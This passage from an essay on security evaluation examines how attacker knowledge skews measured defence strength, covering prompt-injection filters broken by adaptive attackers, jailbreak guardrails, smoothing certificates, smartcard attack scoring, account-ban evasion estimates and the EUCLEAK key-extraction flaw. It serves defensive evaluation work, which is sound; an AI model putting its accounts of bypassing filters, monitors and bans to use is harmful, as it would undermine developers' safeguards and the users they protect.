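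Filters can also look better than they are if they block legitimate tasks. With PIGuard, the filter that did best, an agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of legitimate tasks, down from 74% without it. A certificate that gives only the attack success rate would not show this drop.

The study's overall results can't separate the effects of knowing a defence, computing power and human effort, because all three increased together. The attackers had far more computing power than the original testers, and over 500 people took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

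The attackers also differed in what they knew about the defences. One kind of automated attacker, which learned by trial and error, received the method section of each defence's paper. The people in the competition did not know there might be defences, yet they beat every challenge. The competition is therefore better evidence of what outsiders can do, because its attackers succeeded without inside information.

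The competition also shows why a safety claim must distinguish how often attempts succeed from whether any attacker succeeds. Against MELON, one of the two defences that rely on a secret, at most 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any model. A developer could report that low rate as strong resistance, but a customer might care more that at least one attacker succeeded.

Some breaks took few queries, with a median of only 14 for successful searches against Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting. The researchers set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence worked at all. A certificate's claim is usually narrower, so a laboratory testing it should record the messages, accounts, money and hours used in each successful attack, to show readers which attacks the stated attacker could have carried out.

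### Experiments that vary the attacker's knowledge

Nasr and colleagues made one comparison that comes close to isolating the effect of the attacker's knowledge of the defence. The defence in that comparison, MELON, runs an AI agent twice, the second time with a dummy task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON treats the action as coming from text the agent read rather than from its user. MELON relies on the attacker not knowing the dummy task.

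An automated attack search with no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time on one model, Llama 3.3 70B. When the researchers gave it MELON's paper and implementation, it quickly found a way to exploit the difference between the defence's two runs and succeeded 95% of the time. Secrecy therefore lowered the success rate by about 19 percentage points, but most attacks still succeeded. This result covers one defence on one model and may not hold for others.

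A more recent experiment has three levels of knowledge. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, describe a defence that Uber uses for its customer-facing AI agents. A small language model compares each message and each reply with a list of things the agent is supposed to do, and blocks anything that doesn't fit. The developers had six AI models, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, try to get past it. The attackers knew one of the following:

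- its general architecture
- the exact model it used and the structure of its prompt
- the full list of allowed requests, word for word

The full list helped attackers most. The defence still blocked over 85% of attacks from the most capable attacking model when it had the list, and 90% or more in all other cases. Once attackers knew that the guardrail existed, knowing which model it used gave them no further advantage. This fits the honeypot experiment, in which attackers gained from being told the specific signs to look for.

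The evidence is too thin to conclude that a developer can reveal everything except the list. The defence's developers tested it themselves and described the test in a single paragraph, without sample sizes. The figures "over 85%" and "90% or more" are only lower limits, so they are consistent with a fall from 91% to 86% or from 99% to 86%.

The attacking models also refused to attack in 17% to 71% of first turns because of their own safety training. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, refuses 71 of them and writes 29 real attacks, of which 14 get through. The defence has blocked 86% of attempts if refusals count as blocked attacks, but only 52% (15 of 29) if refusals are left out. Pal and colleagues don't say how they counted refusals, and the attackers had further turns if the first one failed, so readers can't correct the published figures.

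They think real attackers are unlikely to get the list. That may be true of its exact wording, but anyone can ask the agent for different things and note which requests it accepts. By the four questions about secrets, the list's general content is easy to learn, so an evaluator should assume that the attacker knows it.

The chat laboratory could run a better version of this experiment by giving each group of testers the same hours and accounts, and using attacking models that don't refuse. It should also report refusals separately from blocked attacks.

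### Tests that tell the defence too much

An evaluation can also go wrong because the defence receives too much information. When the chat laboratory disguises a request for malicious code, it records both the disguised message and the plain request. If its software accidentally passes the plain request to the filter, the filter will almost certainly block it, even though a real attacker would send only the disguised version.

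In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes. They put WildGuard, a filter that reads only text, in front of two AI models that accept both text and images. For each set of 100 harmful requests, they counted how many the filter blocked and how many the model refused.

| What the filter received | Filter blocks | Model refusals | Filter's share of all refusals |
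|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder text, with the request hidden in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41% to 45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

Attackers can bring about the first two situations, but the third can happen only in a test. The attack success rate fell from between 25% and 48% in the second situation to 1% in the third. The filter, the models and the attacks were the same throughout, and all three situations would have had the same description in a typical results table.

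The extra information helped some defences more than others. It improved WildGuard's apparent results by 24 to 47 percentage points, and those of ECSO, a defence that describes an image in words and answers again from the description, by 12 to 36 points. ECSO's largest measured benefit in any test fell from 63 points to 3, and was no longer statistically significant, when it received only what an attacker would send.

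SemanticSmooth rewords each message several times and takes a majority vote over the model's answers. It cut the success rate of one type of attack from 57% to about 2%, with or without the extra information. Its protection comes from the rewording, so it doesn't need to detect the hidden request.

Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to released test software in which a single field has to serve as both the original request and the attacker's message. Four other test programs and a widely used benchmark neither reliably separated the two nor guarded against confusing them. But they found no other published result that this confusion had inflated, so they have shown a risk in how researchers build tests rather than a widespread error in the literature.

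A laboratory can save the exact input that each defence received during the test and compare a sample with live traffic to check that they match. It can also count the filter's blocks and the model's refusals separately without extra work, because a block replaces the model's reply. If the model's refusals account for nearly all the stopped attacks, the service may still be safe, but the developer can't credit the filter, and a change of model could remove most of the protection.

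### Guarantees that don't depend on the attacker's knowledge

Unlike any team of testers, a mathematical proof can set an upper limit on S, the best success rate any attacker could reach.

The best-known method for image classifiers is randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, show an ordinary classifier many copies of the same image, each with different random noise added. The smoothed classifier outputs the class that the ordinary classifier gives most often.

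Suppose there are two classes. The noise added to each pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the classifier picks the more common class with probability p, which is above one half. Then no change to the image smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. A change of size 1 could take one pixel from black to white, or alter 100 pixels by about a tenth of the full range.

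The proof uses the worst classifier consistent with p, which divides the images into two classes along a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. After a change of size d, the probability of the original answer is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, this lower bound is 63% for a change of size 1, so the original answer still wins the vote. The bound falls to 50% when d = 1.16.

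This argument does not depend on what the attacker knows about the classifier. *RRISE* (2026), a paper on reducing the computation that smoothing requires, states that the guarantee holds for any change within the radius, "no matter its source".

If the classifier gives the expected answer for all of 300 noisy copies of an image, the arithmetic used for the laboratory's 300 failed attacks gives a 95% lower bound of about 0.99 on p. Here, unlike in the laboratory's test, the theorem turns an average over random noise into a guarantee against the worst small change, so even 300 samples are enough to certify a radius of 1.16. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 samples per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of error.

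The attacker can know the model, the code and the amount of noise, but must not know the random values, which work like a key that changes with every use. Someone who could predict those values might design an image that fools the particular copies made with them.

The proof also leaves out a good deal that a customer might care about:

- It covers only small changes by this measure of size. Rotating the image slightly may be a much larger change, though a person would hardly notice.
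- It guarantees that the answer stays the same, but the answer may have been wrong to begin with. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, and for only 12% at a radius of 3.
- An attacker may be able to make the system decline to answer, because it abstains when the vote is too close.
- It applies to one image at a time, and checking each one is slow. *RRISE* puts the cost of certifying 50,000 ImageNet images at over 1,500 hours of GPU time.

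Language models pose a harder problem. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that words have no direct equivalent of noise that slightly shifts a pixel's brightness. Researchers have instead tried changing random characters or words in copies of a message and combining the model's answers by vote.

SmoothLLM, the first such defence to offer a certificate against jailbreaks, changes characters in the prompt. Its certificate covers attacks that add a string of characters to a harmful request, and it assumes that such an attack always fails once at least k of those characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested that assumption on two small, older models, Llama 2 and Vicuna. The attacks succeeded less often as more characters changed, but the success rate never dropped to zero, and in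 one case it levelled off at about 1.3%.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra propose a certificate that allows for a small chance that an attack succeeds, which they estimate from measured attacks. This is more realistic, but it gives up the main advantage of a proof, because the estimate holds only for attacks like those measured. They also assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defence's random changes. The mathematics is sound, but the certificate has the same weakness as a static test.

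A newer method has a similar gap. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, alter several copies of each message, repair the text and let the model's answers vote on whether to refuse. Let α be the chance that the model refuses any one copy. They prove that the vote goes the right way with probability at least 1 − ε if

α ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N),

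where N is the number of copies. For a 95% chance of refusal with ten copies, α must be at least 0.89. With 100 copies, 0.62 is enough.

But α depends on the attacker's message, and Lin and colleagues have no lower limit on α that holds for every message. An attacker who finds wording that the model refuses only 30% of the time will usually win the vote, and adding copies makes that more likely. Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem because they measure p on one image, and their theorem covers every nearby image the attacker might choose.

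Lin and colleagues mention a defence with a firmer guarantee, erase-and-check, which ensures that an attack up to a certain strength can't make a harmful message pass as safe, but it tends to refuse harmless requests. A limit on the attack's strength is also less useful for the chat service than for images, because someone who wants malicious code can rewrite the whole request, whereas a doctored photograph can't be changed much if it has to look genuine. For now, no known proof of this kind would support the chat developer's claim, so its certificate has to rest on attacks that people have tried.

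Some AI agents can get a stronger guarantee from their design. If an agent commits to a plan before reading any untrusted text, nothing in that text can add an action to the plan, however much the attacker knows about the defence. Nasr and colleagues left such defences out of their study because prompt injection was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. They note that this design suits only a limited set of tasks, since many agents need to read something before they can decide what to do.

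## Adjusting the result for attackers who know less

When an informed team breaks a system, evaluators still have to estimate how much effort the same attack would take without inside help before they can judge the risk from outsiders. A laboratory testing a chat system, for example, may have needed the filter's rules, its live scores and accounts that nobody banned. Smartcard laboratories have a points system for making this adjustment. AI developers have no agreed equivalent, and estimate the extra effort in hours, accounts or flagged messages.

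### Scoring an attack on a smartcard

The Joint Interpretation Library's guidance (version 3.2.1, February 2024) splits every attack into two phases, which I will call finding and repeating. Finding covers inventing the attack, showing that it works on the real card, and writing a script of step-by-step instructions. In the repeating phase, a different attacker follows the script on another card. The general Common Criteria method has no such split, but card issuers need to know how hard the next break will be once the script is on the internet.

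Evaluators give each phase points for five factors. In the table, the number before each slash is for finding and the one after is for repeating.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Under an hour 0/0, under a day 1/3, under a week 2/4, under a month 3/6, over a month 5/8 |
| Expertise | Layman 0/0, proficient 2/2, expert 5/4, experts in several fields 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the design | 0/0 if public, 2/2 if restricted, 4/3 if sensitive, 6/5 if critical, 9/not practical if critical+ |
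| Cards used | Under 10 0/0, under 30 1/2, under 100 2/4, over 100 3/6 |
| Equipment | None 0/0, standard 1/2, specialised 3/4, bespoke 5/6, several bespoke kinds 7/8 |

The evaluator adds the scores from both phases. A total of 16 to 20 means the card resists attackers with "basic" attack potential, 21 to 24 means "enhanced-basic", 25 to 30 "moderate", and 31 or more "high". A card with a total below 16 gets no rating. If several attacks work, the one with the lowest total determines the rating.

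The points reflect what an outsider would need, which may be very different from what the laboratory did. If the laboratory already had a suitable procedure from an earlier evaluation, it must still score the attack as if the attacker lacked it. It also estimates how long the attack would take an outsider, regardless of how long its own staff took. An estimate of more than four months earns extra points (6/10) only if measurements support it.

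The knowledge levels depend on how well the developer protects the information:

- Public information is easy for anyone to get, or goes to any customer without conditions.
- Restricted information leaves the company only under a non-disclosure agreement.
- Sensitive information stays within particular teams and on secure computer systems that someone has evaluated.
- Critical information is available only to people who strictly need it, in a physically secure environment that can detect intruders.
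- Critical+ information is known to only a few individuals, and may be unreadable without the developer's own tools.

For the sensitive and critical levels, the developer's word isn't enough, and auditors have to inspect the site.

Knowledge usually adds points only in the finding phase, because the script contains whatever the next attacker needs. If the finder extracts a master key that every card shares, repeating the attack adds no points. The guidance acknowledges that full sharing is a worst-case assumption, since rival criminal groups may keep their methods to themselves.

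The European Union's certification scheme has adopted the same method. *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), a page kept by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists a final second version dated 16 December 2025 as the current one. CENELEC's *prEN 50764:2026* (2026), a draft European standard for smartcard platforms, sets requirements for both moderate and high attack potential, so a few points can decide which requirements a card meets.

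### Two scores for the same attack

Open samples, the special cards that let an evaluator bypass some defences, are a sixth factor. Using them adds 2 points if the developer's control over them is restricted, 5 if it is sensitive and 9 if it is critical. These points apply only to finding the attack, because anyone repeating it must use an ordinary card.

An evaluator who used open samples must first describe how an attacker could carry out the attack on the real card. The evaluator then scores the attack twice, with the samples and without them, and normally takes the lower total, because an attacker can choose between stealing a sample and working without one, and will prefer the easier option.

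In an invented example, a laser pulse aimed at the right spot at the right moment makes a card skip its PIN check. The laboratory used design documents rated sensitive. With an open sample, also rated sensitive, it found the spot in three weeks and ruined only a few cards. It estimates that an attacker without the sample would need more than a month and about 60 cards.

| | Without open samples | With open samples |
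|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 | 3 |
| Expertise (expert) | 5 | 5 |
| Knowledge (sensitive) | 4 | 4 |
| Cards used | 2 | 0 |
| Equipment (specialised) | 3 | 3 |
| Open samples (sensitive) | – | 5 |
| **Finding** | **19** | **20** |
| **Repeating** | **9** | **9** |
| **Total** | **28** | **29** |

Repeating the attack scores 9 because a proficient person (2) with a laser workstation (4) can follow the script in less than a day (3). The result is 28, so the card resists attackers with moderate attack potential but fails if the certificate requires resistance to those with high attack potential. The two totals should usually be close, as they are here. If they aren't, the laboratory must investigate further before settling on a rating.

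The lower-total rule has an exception for attacks that are "not practical" without open samples. In that case, the evaluator discards the score with samples, and the card counts as resisting attackers with high attack potential. The exception also requires that the samples not be public and that the developer formally state that users can't access the same function on ordinary cards. If the developer later withdraws that statement, the laboratory must reassess the card.

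An attack can be impractical because it uses up too many cards. If the developer plans to make n cards, the limit for finding is 2,000 or n/(1 + (log₁₀ n)²), whichever is smaller. Suppose the card in the example disables itself so readily that an attacker without a sample would ruin 1,500 cards instead of 60. In a production run of 20,000, the limit is 1,025, so the attack is impractical and the card passes. In a run of a million, the limit is 2,000, so the 1,500 ruined cards add just 3 points, both totals come to 29, and the card fails. The card is the same in both cases, but the difference is reasonable because an attacker can collect 1,500 cards much more easily when a million are in circulation.

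An attack can also be impractical because it takes too long. If each card has its own key and the issuer blocks lost cards within days, a method that takes a week to extract the key is useless. But even an attack that takes a year may be worthwhile if all the cards share one key.

This exception protects developers from failing because of an advantage that only the laboratory had. But it depends on an estimate of how many cards a search would have destroyed, and nobody carried out that search. A developer who wants to pass has an incentive to argue for a high number.

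The rules also guard against assuming that attackers have nothing like an open sample. A cheaper or older product already on sale, which the guidance calls a "sibling product", may have the same chip with fewer protections. If people can buy one freely but don't generally know that it can stand in for an open sample, the sample in the example scores 2 points instead of 5, and the card's result falls from 28 to 26. If its usefulness is also public knowledge, the sample scores 0 and the result is 24.

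### Points for guarding the documents

Now suppose that the card, the laser and the attack all stay the same, and only the protection of the design documents changes.

| Protection of the documents | Total without samples | Total with samples | The card resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 24 | 25 | Enhanced-basic |
| Restricted | 26 | 27 | Moderate |
| Sensitive | 28 | 29 | Moderate |
| Critical | 30 | 31 | Moderate |
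| Critical+ | 33 | 34 | High |

The card passes at the high level if only a few people can see the documents, but fails by seven points if the documents later leak to the public.

There is a decent case for awarding points for secrecy, even though it looks like security through obscurity. The score is meant to measure how hard an attack is to carry out, and stealing well-guarded documents is expensive and risky. Auditors check how the documents are guarded, so the developer can't earn the points just by declaring them secret. A card with a fully public design can still reach 31, because the other factors can add up to 53 points without open samples.

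The weights are harder to defend. Needing critical+ documents instead of public ones adds 9 points to the finding phase, while a search of more than four months adds 6 and an expert attacker adds 5. So a few employees keeping documents secret can count for more than months of skilled work. Industry experts, including representatives of the companies that make the cards, agreed on these numbers, which can't be derived from first principles.

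Secrets in documents are also hard to replace after a leak, because the developer can't redesign a chip that millions of people already carry. One leak lowers the score of every card sold, and the developer may not find out about it.

I think the score is a sound estimate of how difficult the attack is on the day of the evaluation, provided that the laboratory looks for other ways to get the same knowledge. The researchers who photographed the MIFARE Classic chip layer by layer didn't need its maker's documents. If an attacker could do the same to the card in the example, they would need experts in two fields (7 points instead of 5) and a reverse-engineering workstation, which counts as bespoke equipment (5 instead of 3), but no secret documents (0). If the time and the number of cards stay in the same brackets, finding the attack scores 5 + 7 + 0 + 2 + 5 = 19 and the total is 28. The developer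 would then gain nothing by protecting the documents at the critical+ level, because the attacker doesn't need them.

The score is a poor guide to how well the card will resist attack over its lifetime. An evaluator can show how much the score depends on secrecy by recalculating it as if the documents were public. In the example, this lowers the score from 33 to 24. An issuer whose cards will stay in use for years should care at least as much about the 24, since a leak at any point would mean evaluating the card again.

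Adding the scores for the two phases together also hides how hard an attack is to repeat, which issuers need to know. An attack that scores 26 for finding and 2 for repeating gets the same total as one that scores 14 for each. But once the scripts are public, almost anyone can use the first attack, while the second still takes considerable skill, time or equipment. The guidance keeps the phases separate because users of certificates need this distinction, but it bases the rating on their sum.

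Outsiders also can't easily check whether laboratories score attacks fairly. The published guidance gives only outlines of the attacks, and laboratories have to ask the certification bodies for detailed examples. Eurosmart (2026), a smartcard industry association, argued in a response to an EU consultation that attack catalogues must stay protected because they contain highly sensitive methods. That is a reasonable argument for protecting the methods, which could help attackers break many products, but a weaker one for withholding the points that each type of attack received.

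The table would need new weights before anyone used it for software. Suppose an expert (5) spent over a month (5) and more than 100 accounts (3) finding a way past the chat service's filter, with an ordinary computer (1) and restricted documents (2). Anyone can then copy the method in a few minutes using a computer (2). Counting accounts as cards, the total is 18, which is only basic, largely because a software attack is so easy to repeat. GlobalPlatform (2026), which sets standards for secure chips and their software, has a group of attack experts working on a rating method that draws on the smartcard one but allows for how software differs. One problem it lists is how to rate a weakness that nobody can show is exploitable.

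### OpenAI's tests with the bans switched off

AI developers have started to publish arguments about how far a briefed evaluation overstates the danger, though without a points table. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute, starting in May 2025, tested the defences against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the institute much the same kinds of help as Anthropic did, including prototypes and models without refusal training. It also let the institute read the written reasoning of the AI monitors that checked for misuse, and switched off its system for banning accounts.

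The institute looked for universal jailbreaks and sent in more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI fixed some of the problems in its software, changed how it enforced its policies, and retrained some of its classifiers. Then the institute tested again.

OpenAI points out that real attackers wouldn't have these advantages. By the end, finding a universal attack that got past all the monitoring took sophisticated techniques and set off many flags. OpenAI concludes that its monitoring would probably detect a malicious user who tried to develop such an attack, and that the user would eventually lose the account.

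The argument is plausible, and it is the right kind of argument to make, because it is based on a specific advantage that the testers had and the difficulty an outsider would face without it. But OpenAI doesn't say how many flags the testers set off, how many it takes to get banned, or how long a banned user would need to come back. The institute's short post about the collaboration doesn't mention bans. OpenAI also reports that the institute found faults in the product's configuration that let harmful content in or out without triggering any moderation. OpenAI fixed them, but an attacker who used them before then would have set off no flags.

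In another test from the same account, the US government's CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and use a computer on someone's behalf. At first, its experts thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. They later combined the flaws with a prompt injection and got an attack that worked about half the time. It could take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. If CAISI had relied on its first judgement, it would have discounted a weakness that real attackers could have exploited.

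Counting the testers' effort is still much more informative than recording only that they got through. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute has found weaknesses in every system it tested, so all of them would fail a pass-or-fail test. But for some kinds of harmful request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one of two models released six months apart as they needed for the other.

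Effort figures go out of date quickly, though. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's defences against malicious cyber requests. OpenAI then updated the defences several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the old defences, and nobody outside the company could say how long the new ones would take to break.

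### How many accounts an attack would cost

The chat developer can turn OpenAI's kind of argument into a number. Suppose the laboratory sent 10,000 probes with account bans turned off before it found a method that works, and the service flagged 30% of them, or 3,000. The service bans an account after five flags, so an outsider who made the same search would lose about 600 accounts.

The developer's written claim covers an attacker with 20 accounts, enough for about 333 probes at the same rate. If each probe were equally likely to find the method, and finding it took 10,000 probes on average, this attacker would succeed about 3% of the time. On these figures, the laboratory's break doesn't refute the developer's claim.

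The estimate is only as good as its assumptions, and attackers can get round several of them.

| The attacker | Probes on the live service | Share flagged | Accounts lost or used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches as the laboratory did | 10,000 | 30% | 600 |
| Learns to probe without attracting attention | 10,000 | 3% | 60 |
| Rehearses elsewhere first | 200 | 30% | 12 |
| Copies a method that someone posted | 1 or 2 | Any | 1 |

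The 30% may be too high because the testers knew nobody would ban them, so they had no reason to hide what they were doing. A real attacker would space out the risky messages and mix them with innocent ones.

An attacker can avoid most of the flags by rehearsing offline. If the developer built its filter from a public model, anyone can practise against that model on their own computer without risking an account. An older version of the chat service with weaker monitoring might also work for practice. The laboratory should find out which of these sibling products exist before it counts the bans as protection. In the table, rehearsal reduces the number of accounts the attacker needs to 12, and the attacker has 20.

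Sharing makes the estimate even less reliable. If one person uses 600 accounts to find an attack and posts the method online, everyone else needs only one account. The laboratory should therefore report separate figures for finding the attack and repeating it, as smartcard laboratories do, and should never present 600 as the number of accounts every attacker needs.

Accounts may also be cheap. The 600 accounts would cost $15,000 at $25 each, far more than the $500 in the developer's claim, but only $300 at 50 cents each. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, to train their own. They bought access from commercial resellers, and new accounts replaced those that Anthropic banned. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent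 accounts at once.

Because those buyers were wealthy companies and many of their requests looked harmless individually, the case doesn't show that a lone amateur could keep probing for malicious code through 600 accounts. But a market for such accounts exists, so a developer can't assume that each ban is a serious setback for an attacker.

Some live defences move the estimate in the other direction. If the service can tell that several accounts belong to one person, it may ban the new ones before they collect five flags. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the company trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. An attacker on a service like that faces a stricter system as the search goes on. Testers who work with enforcement switched off don't face the stricter system, so an attack they find might fail for a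 flagged user, and 10,000 probes might not be enough.

The laboratory can check part of the estimate directly. Once it has a working method, it can give new testers fresh accounts, switch the bans back on and ask them to repeat the attack. Other testers who haven't seen the method can search for one under the same conditions until they use up their 20 accounts. Even a small trial would give the developer a measured flag rate for testers who can be banned.

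### From testing effort to expected harm

A developer who knows that an attack takes 200 hours still has to decide whether that is enough. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents its example safety case as one way to connect test results to such decisions. The argument uses the testers' effort to estimate a real attacker's effort, and uses that to estimate the harm attackers would cause in a year.

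In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, the imaginary developer lets testers keep accounts it would normally ban, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for weaknesses. It tells them each time they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty to their score. Their pay depends partly on that score, so they still have a reason to avoid attention, which keeps careless testers from distorting the account estimate.

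A separate team measures the time penalty for each ban by trying to open new accounts despite the developer's identity checks. Experts adjust the figure to account for methods the team can't legally try, such as buying stolen identities. Suppose a tester finds a universal jailbreak in 60 hours and would have had 35 accounts banned along the way. If each replacement takes four hours, the bans add 140 hours, so getting past the defences takes 200 hours in total.

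The developer makes a similar adjustment for repairs. In normal use, it retrains its defences every 24 hours on any jailbreaks it has found. A tester with a new jailbreak could complete every task on the list before the next update, while a real attacker has use for only a few answers a day. During the test, the developer therefore updates the defences after every three completed requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

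The developer deliberately leaves the testers with one advantage over real attackers. They can check whether an answer is right every five minutes, much like an evaluator who already knows a card's key, while a real attacker might waste weeks on a wrong answer. The developer also makes no adjustment for what the testers know about the defences and attackers don't, whereas a smartcard laboratory would award points for that knowledge. The developer accepts that the safety case may overstate the risk as a result, although the paper warns that developers who are too cautious may end up "crying wolf".

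To estimate harm, the developer needs to know how likely an attacker is to succeed after a given amount of work. Let p_pre(t) be that probability after t hours with an unprotected assistant. Suppose the attacker makes Q requests an hour, and getting r requests past the defences takes an extra E(r) hours. The probability with the protected assistant, p_post, then satisfies

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

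In other words, the attacker makes the same progress as before but takes longer over it. The expected harm in a year is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts, D is the average damage from a success, and f(t) describes how long attackers work before they give up. The risk that the assistant adds, which the paper calls uplift, is R with the protected assistant minus R with no assistant at all.

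Suppose 100 people a year try to carry out a damaging cyberattack. Each hour of work adds 0.01 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success without the chat service and 0.05 points with an unprotected version of it. Getting past the defences takes 200 hours, after which the service answers everything.

| Gives up after | People | Chance with no assistant | Chance with an unprotected assistant | Chance with the protected assistant |
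|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 60 | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| 300 hours | 30 | 3% | 15% | 5% |
| 1,000 hours | 10 | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| **Expected successes a year** | | **2.5** | **12.5** | **6.1** |

People who give up after 100 hours never get past the defences, so they do no better than they would without the service. Those who last 300 hours have 100 left to use it. The most determined people spend only a fifth of their time getting past the defences, and they account for most of the remaining harm.

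The service would add 10 successful attacks a year without its defences and 3.6 with them. If the developer had decided to accept no more than two, it would have to increase the time needed to get past the defences from 200 hours to 400.

In the same calculation, the added risk depends heavily on how much time attackers lose to bans. If bans did not delay them, getting past the defences would take 60 hours and the service would add 7 successes a year. If getting a new account took 15 minutes instead of four hours, the service would add about 6.6. So a developer who misjudges how long it takes to get a new account could be wrong about the added risk by a factor of nearly two.

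Someone may also publish a universal jailbreak after release, and getting past the defences could then take almost no effort for anyone. The imaginary developer keeps paying people to look for weaknesses, and lets them search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets as real attackers might. If the estimated risk is about to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to improve the defences or restrict access. In the paper's simulation, a universal jailbreak took about three months to push the risk over the limit, because attackers still needed time to finish their projects. The simulation assumes that a public jailbreak doesn't tempt more people to try, which seems optimistic.

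The paper calls this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and says that some of its assumptions are false but can be made cautious. The probability curves are probably the hardest part to measure. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested GPT-5.6 Sol with the biological content filters switched off. The best score it reported on a virology test was 53.5%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card. That score is useful evidence of what the model knows, but nobody can infer from it how likely a novice is to succeed after 300 hours, so developers have to estimate that using expert judgement.

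The model also works only for slow attacks. It assumes that nobody can cause serious harm with less than two weeks' work, which gives the developer time to notice a new jailbreak and respond. Someone who wants a single piece of malicious code may need the chat service for only an afternoon. For attackers like that, a month is far too long to leave a known jailbreak working, and the developer would have to show that few people could find or copy one.

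## Checking why an informed evaluation might miss a flaw

A laboratory can score or discount an attack only after somebody has found it. Evaluators with full design knowledge sometimes overlook a serious flaw for years, so even when a system passes, the best attacker's success rate, S, can be far higher than anything the team measured. Security chips made by the German company Infineon are a well-documented example.

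### The flaw in Infineon's chips

The chips are secure elements, microcontrollers that hold secret keys and should protect them even from someone holding the device. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) shows how to extract a key from the secure element in the YubiKey 5, a popular device that people plug in to sign in to websites. Roche works at NinjaLab, a French security company.

To sign a message with a method called ECDSA, the chip picks a fresh random number k and derives from it a number r, which forms half of the signature. The other half is

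s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod N,

where h is a digest of the message, d is the secret key and N is a public constant. The numbers r, s and h aren't secret. Anyone who also learns k for a single signature can rearrange the equation and calculate the key:

d = r⁻¹(ks − h) mod N.

Infineon's software computed k⁻¹ with the extended Euclidean algorithm, a long series of divisions. The time each step took depended on the numbers involved, and an antenna held just above the chip could pick up those times. Infineon had foreseen something like this and had the chip first multiply k by a random number, so the timings revealed only the product. But according to Roche's slides on *EUCLEAK*, the random number was 32 bits long, so a computer could search all of its roughly 4.3 billion possible values.

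Roche found all this without source code. A YubiKey's owner can't choose or see the keys inside it, so Roche bought a Feitian A22, a cheap programmable card with a similar chip, and loaded known keys onto it. The card was in effect an open sample that anyone could buy. After failing to attack another part of the calculation, Roche noticed that the inversion took a different amount of time on each run, which was surprising for such a sensitive operation. Turning that observation into an attack took two years, with long pauses, and at one point Roche considered the project closed for good.

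The finished attack needs a few minutes of measurements on an opened device, about €10,000 of equipment and up to a day of computing. Roche also used a €30,000 oscilloscope, but was confident that a cheaper one would work. The attacker has to return the device before its owner notices. If the device is only a second login step, the attacker must also know the password. Roche advises people to keep using affected keys because they still protect against phishing.

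### Were there really 80 evaluations?

Roche reports that the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations at the highest level. The 14 years run from 2010, when the first certificate on Roche's list was issued, to 2024. A summary chart in the paper adds up to 77 certificates and the detailed tables to 83. But 28 of those 83 are for trusted platform modules (TPMs), chips that protect a computer's start-up. Laboratories tested these at the second-highest level, which leaves 55 evaluations at the highest.

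These figures are also based on the assumption that every version of Infineon's software had the flaw. Roche carried out the full attack on two products, and found strong signs of the flaw in a third and weaker signs in a fourth. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied that all its chips were vulnerable.

Some of these 80 examinations also reused earlier results. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the BSI (2020), re-certified the M7892 B11, the chip version that Roche links to the Feitian card, using results from 2018, although the laboratory renewed a variety of penetration tests. The same chip received five certificates between 2012 and 2020.

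If each of the 55 top-level evaluations had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the probability that all of them would miss it is 0.95⁵⁵, or about 6%. So either each evaluation had a very small chance of finding it, or they tended to miss the same things. The second explanation seems more likely, given how much each evaluation borrowed from the previous one. A customer who counted each new certificate as further evidence of safety would have been badly misled.

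The 2020 certificate was at EAL6, and Roche notes that laboratories see the source code, so lack of information doesn't explain why the evaluators missed the flaw. We can't tell from Roche's account whether they overlooked the varying times or saw them and judged them harmless.

### How Infineon and the certifiers responded

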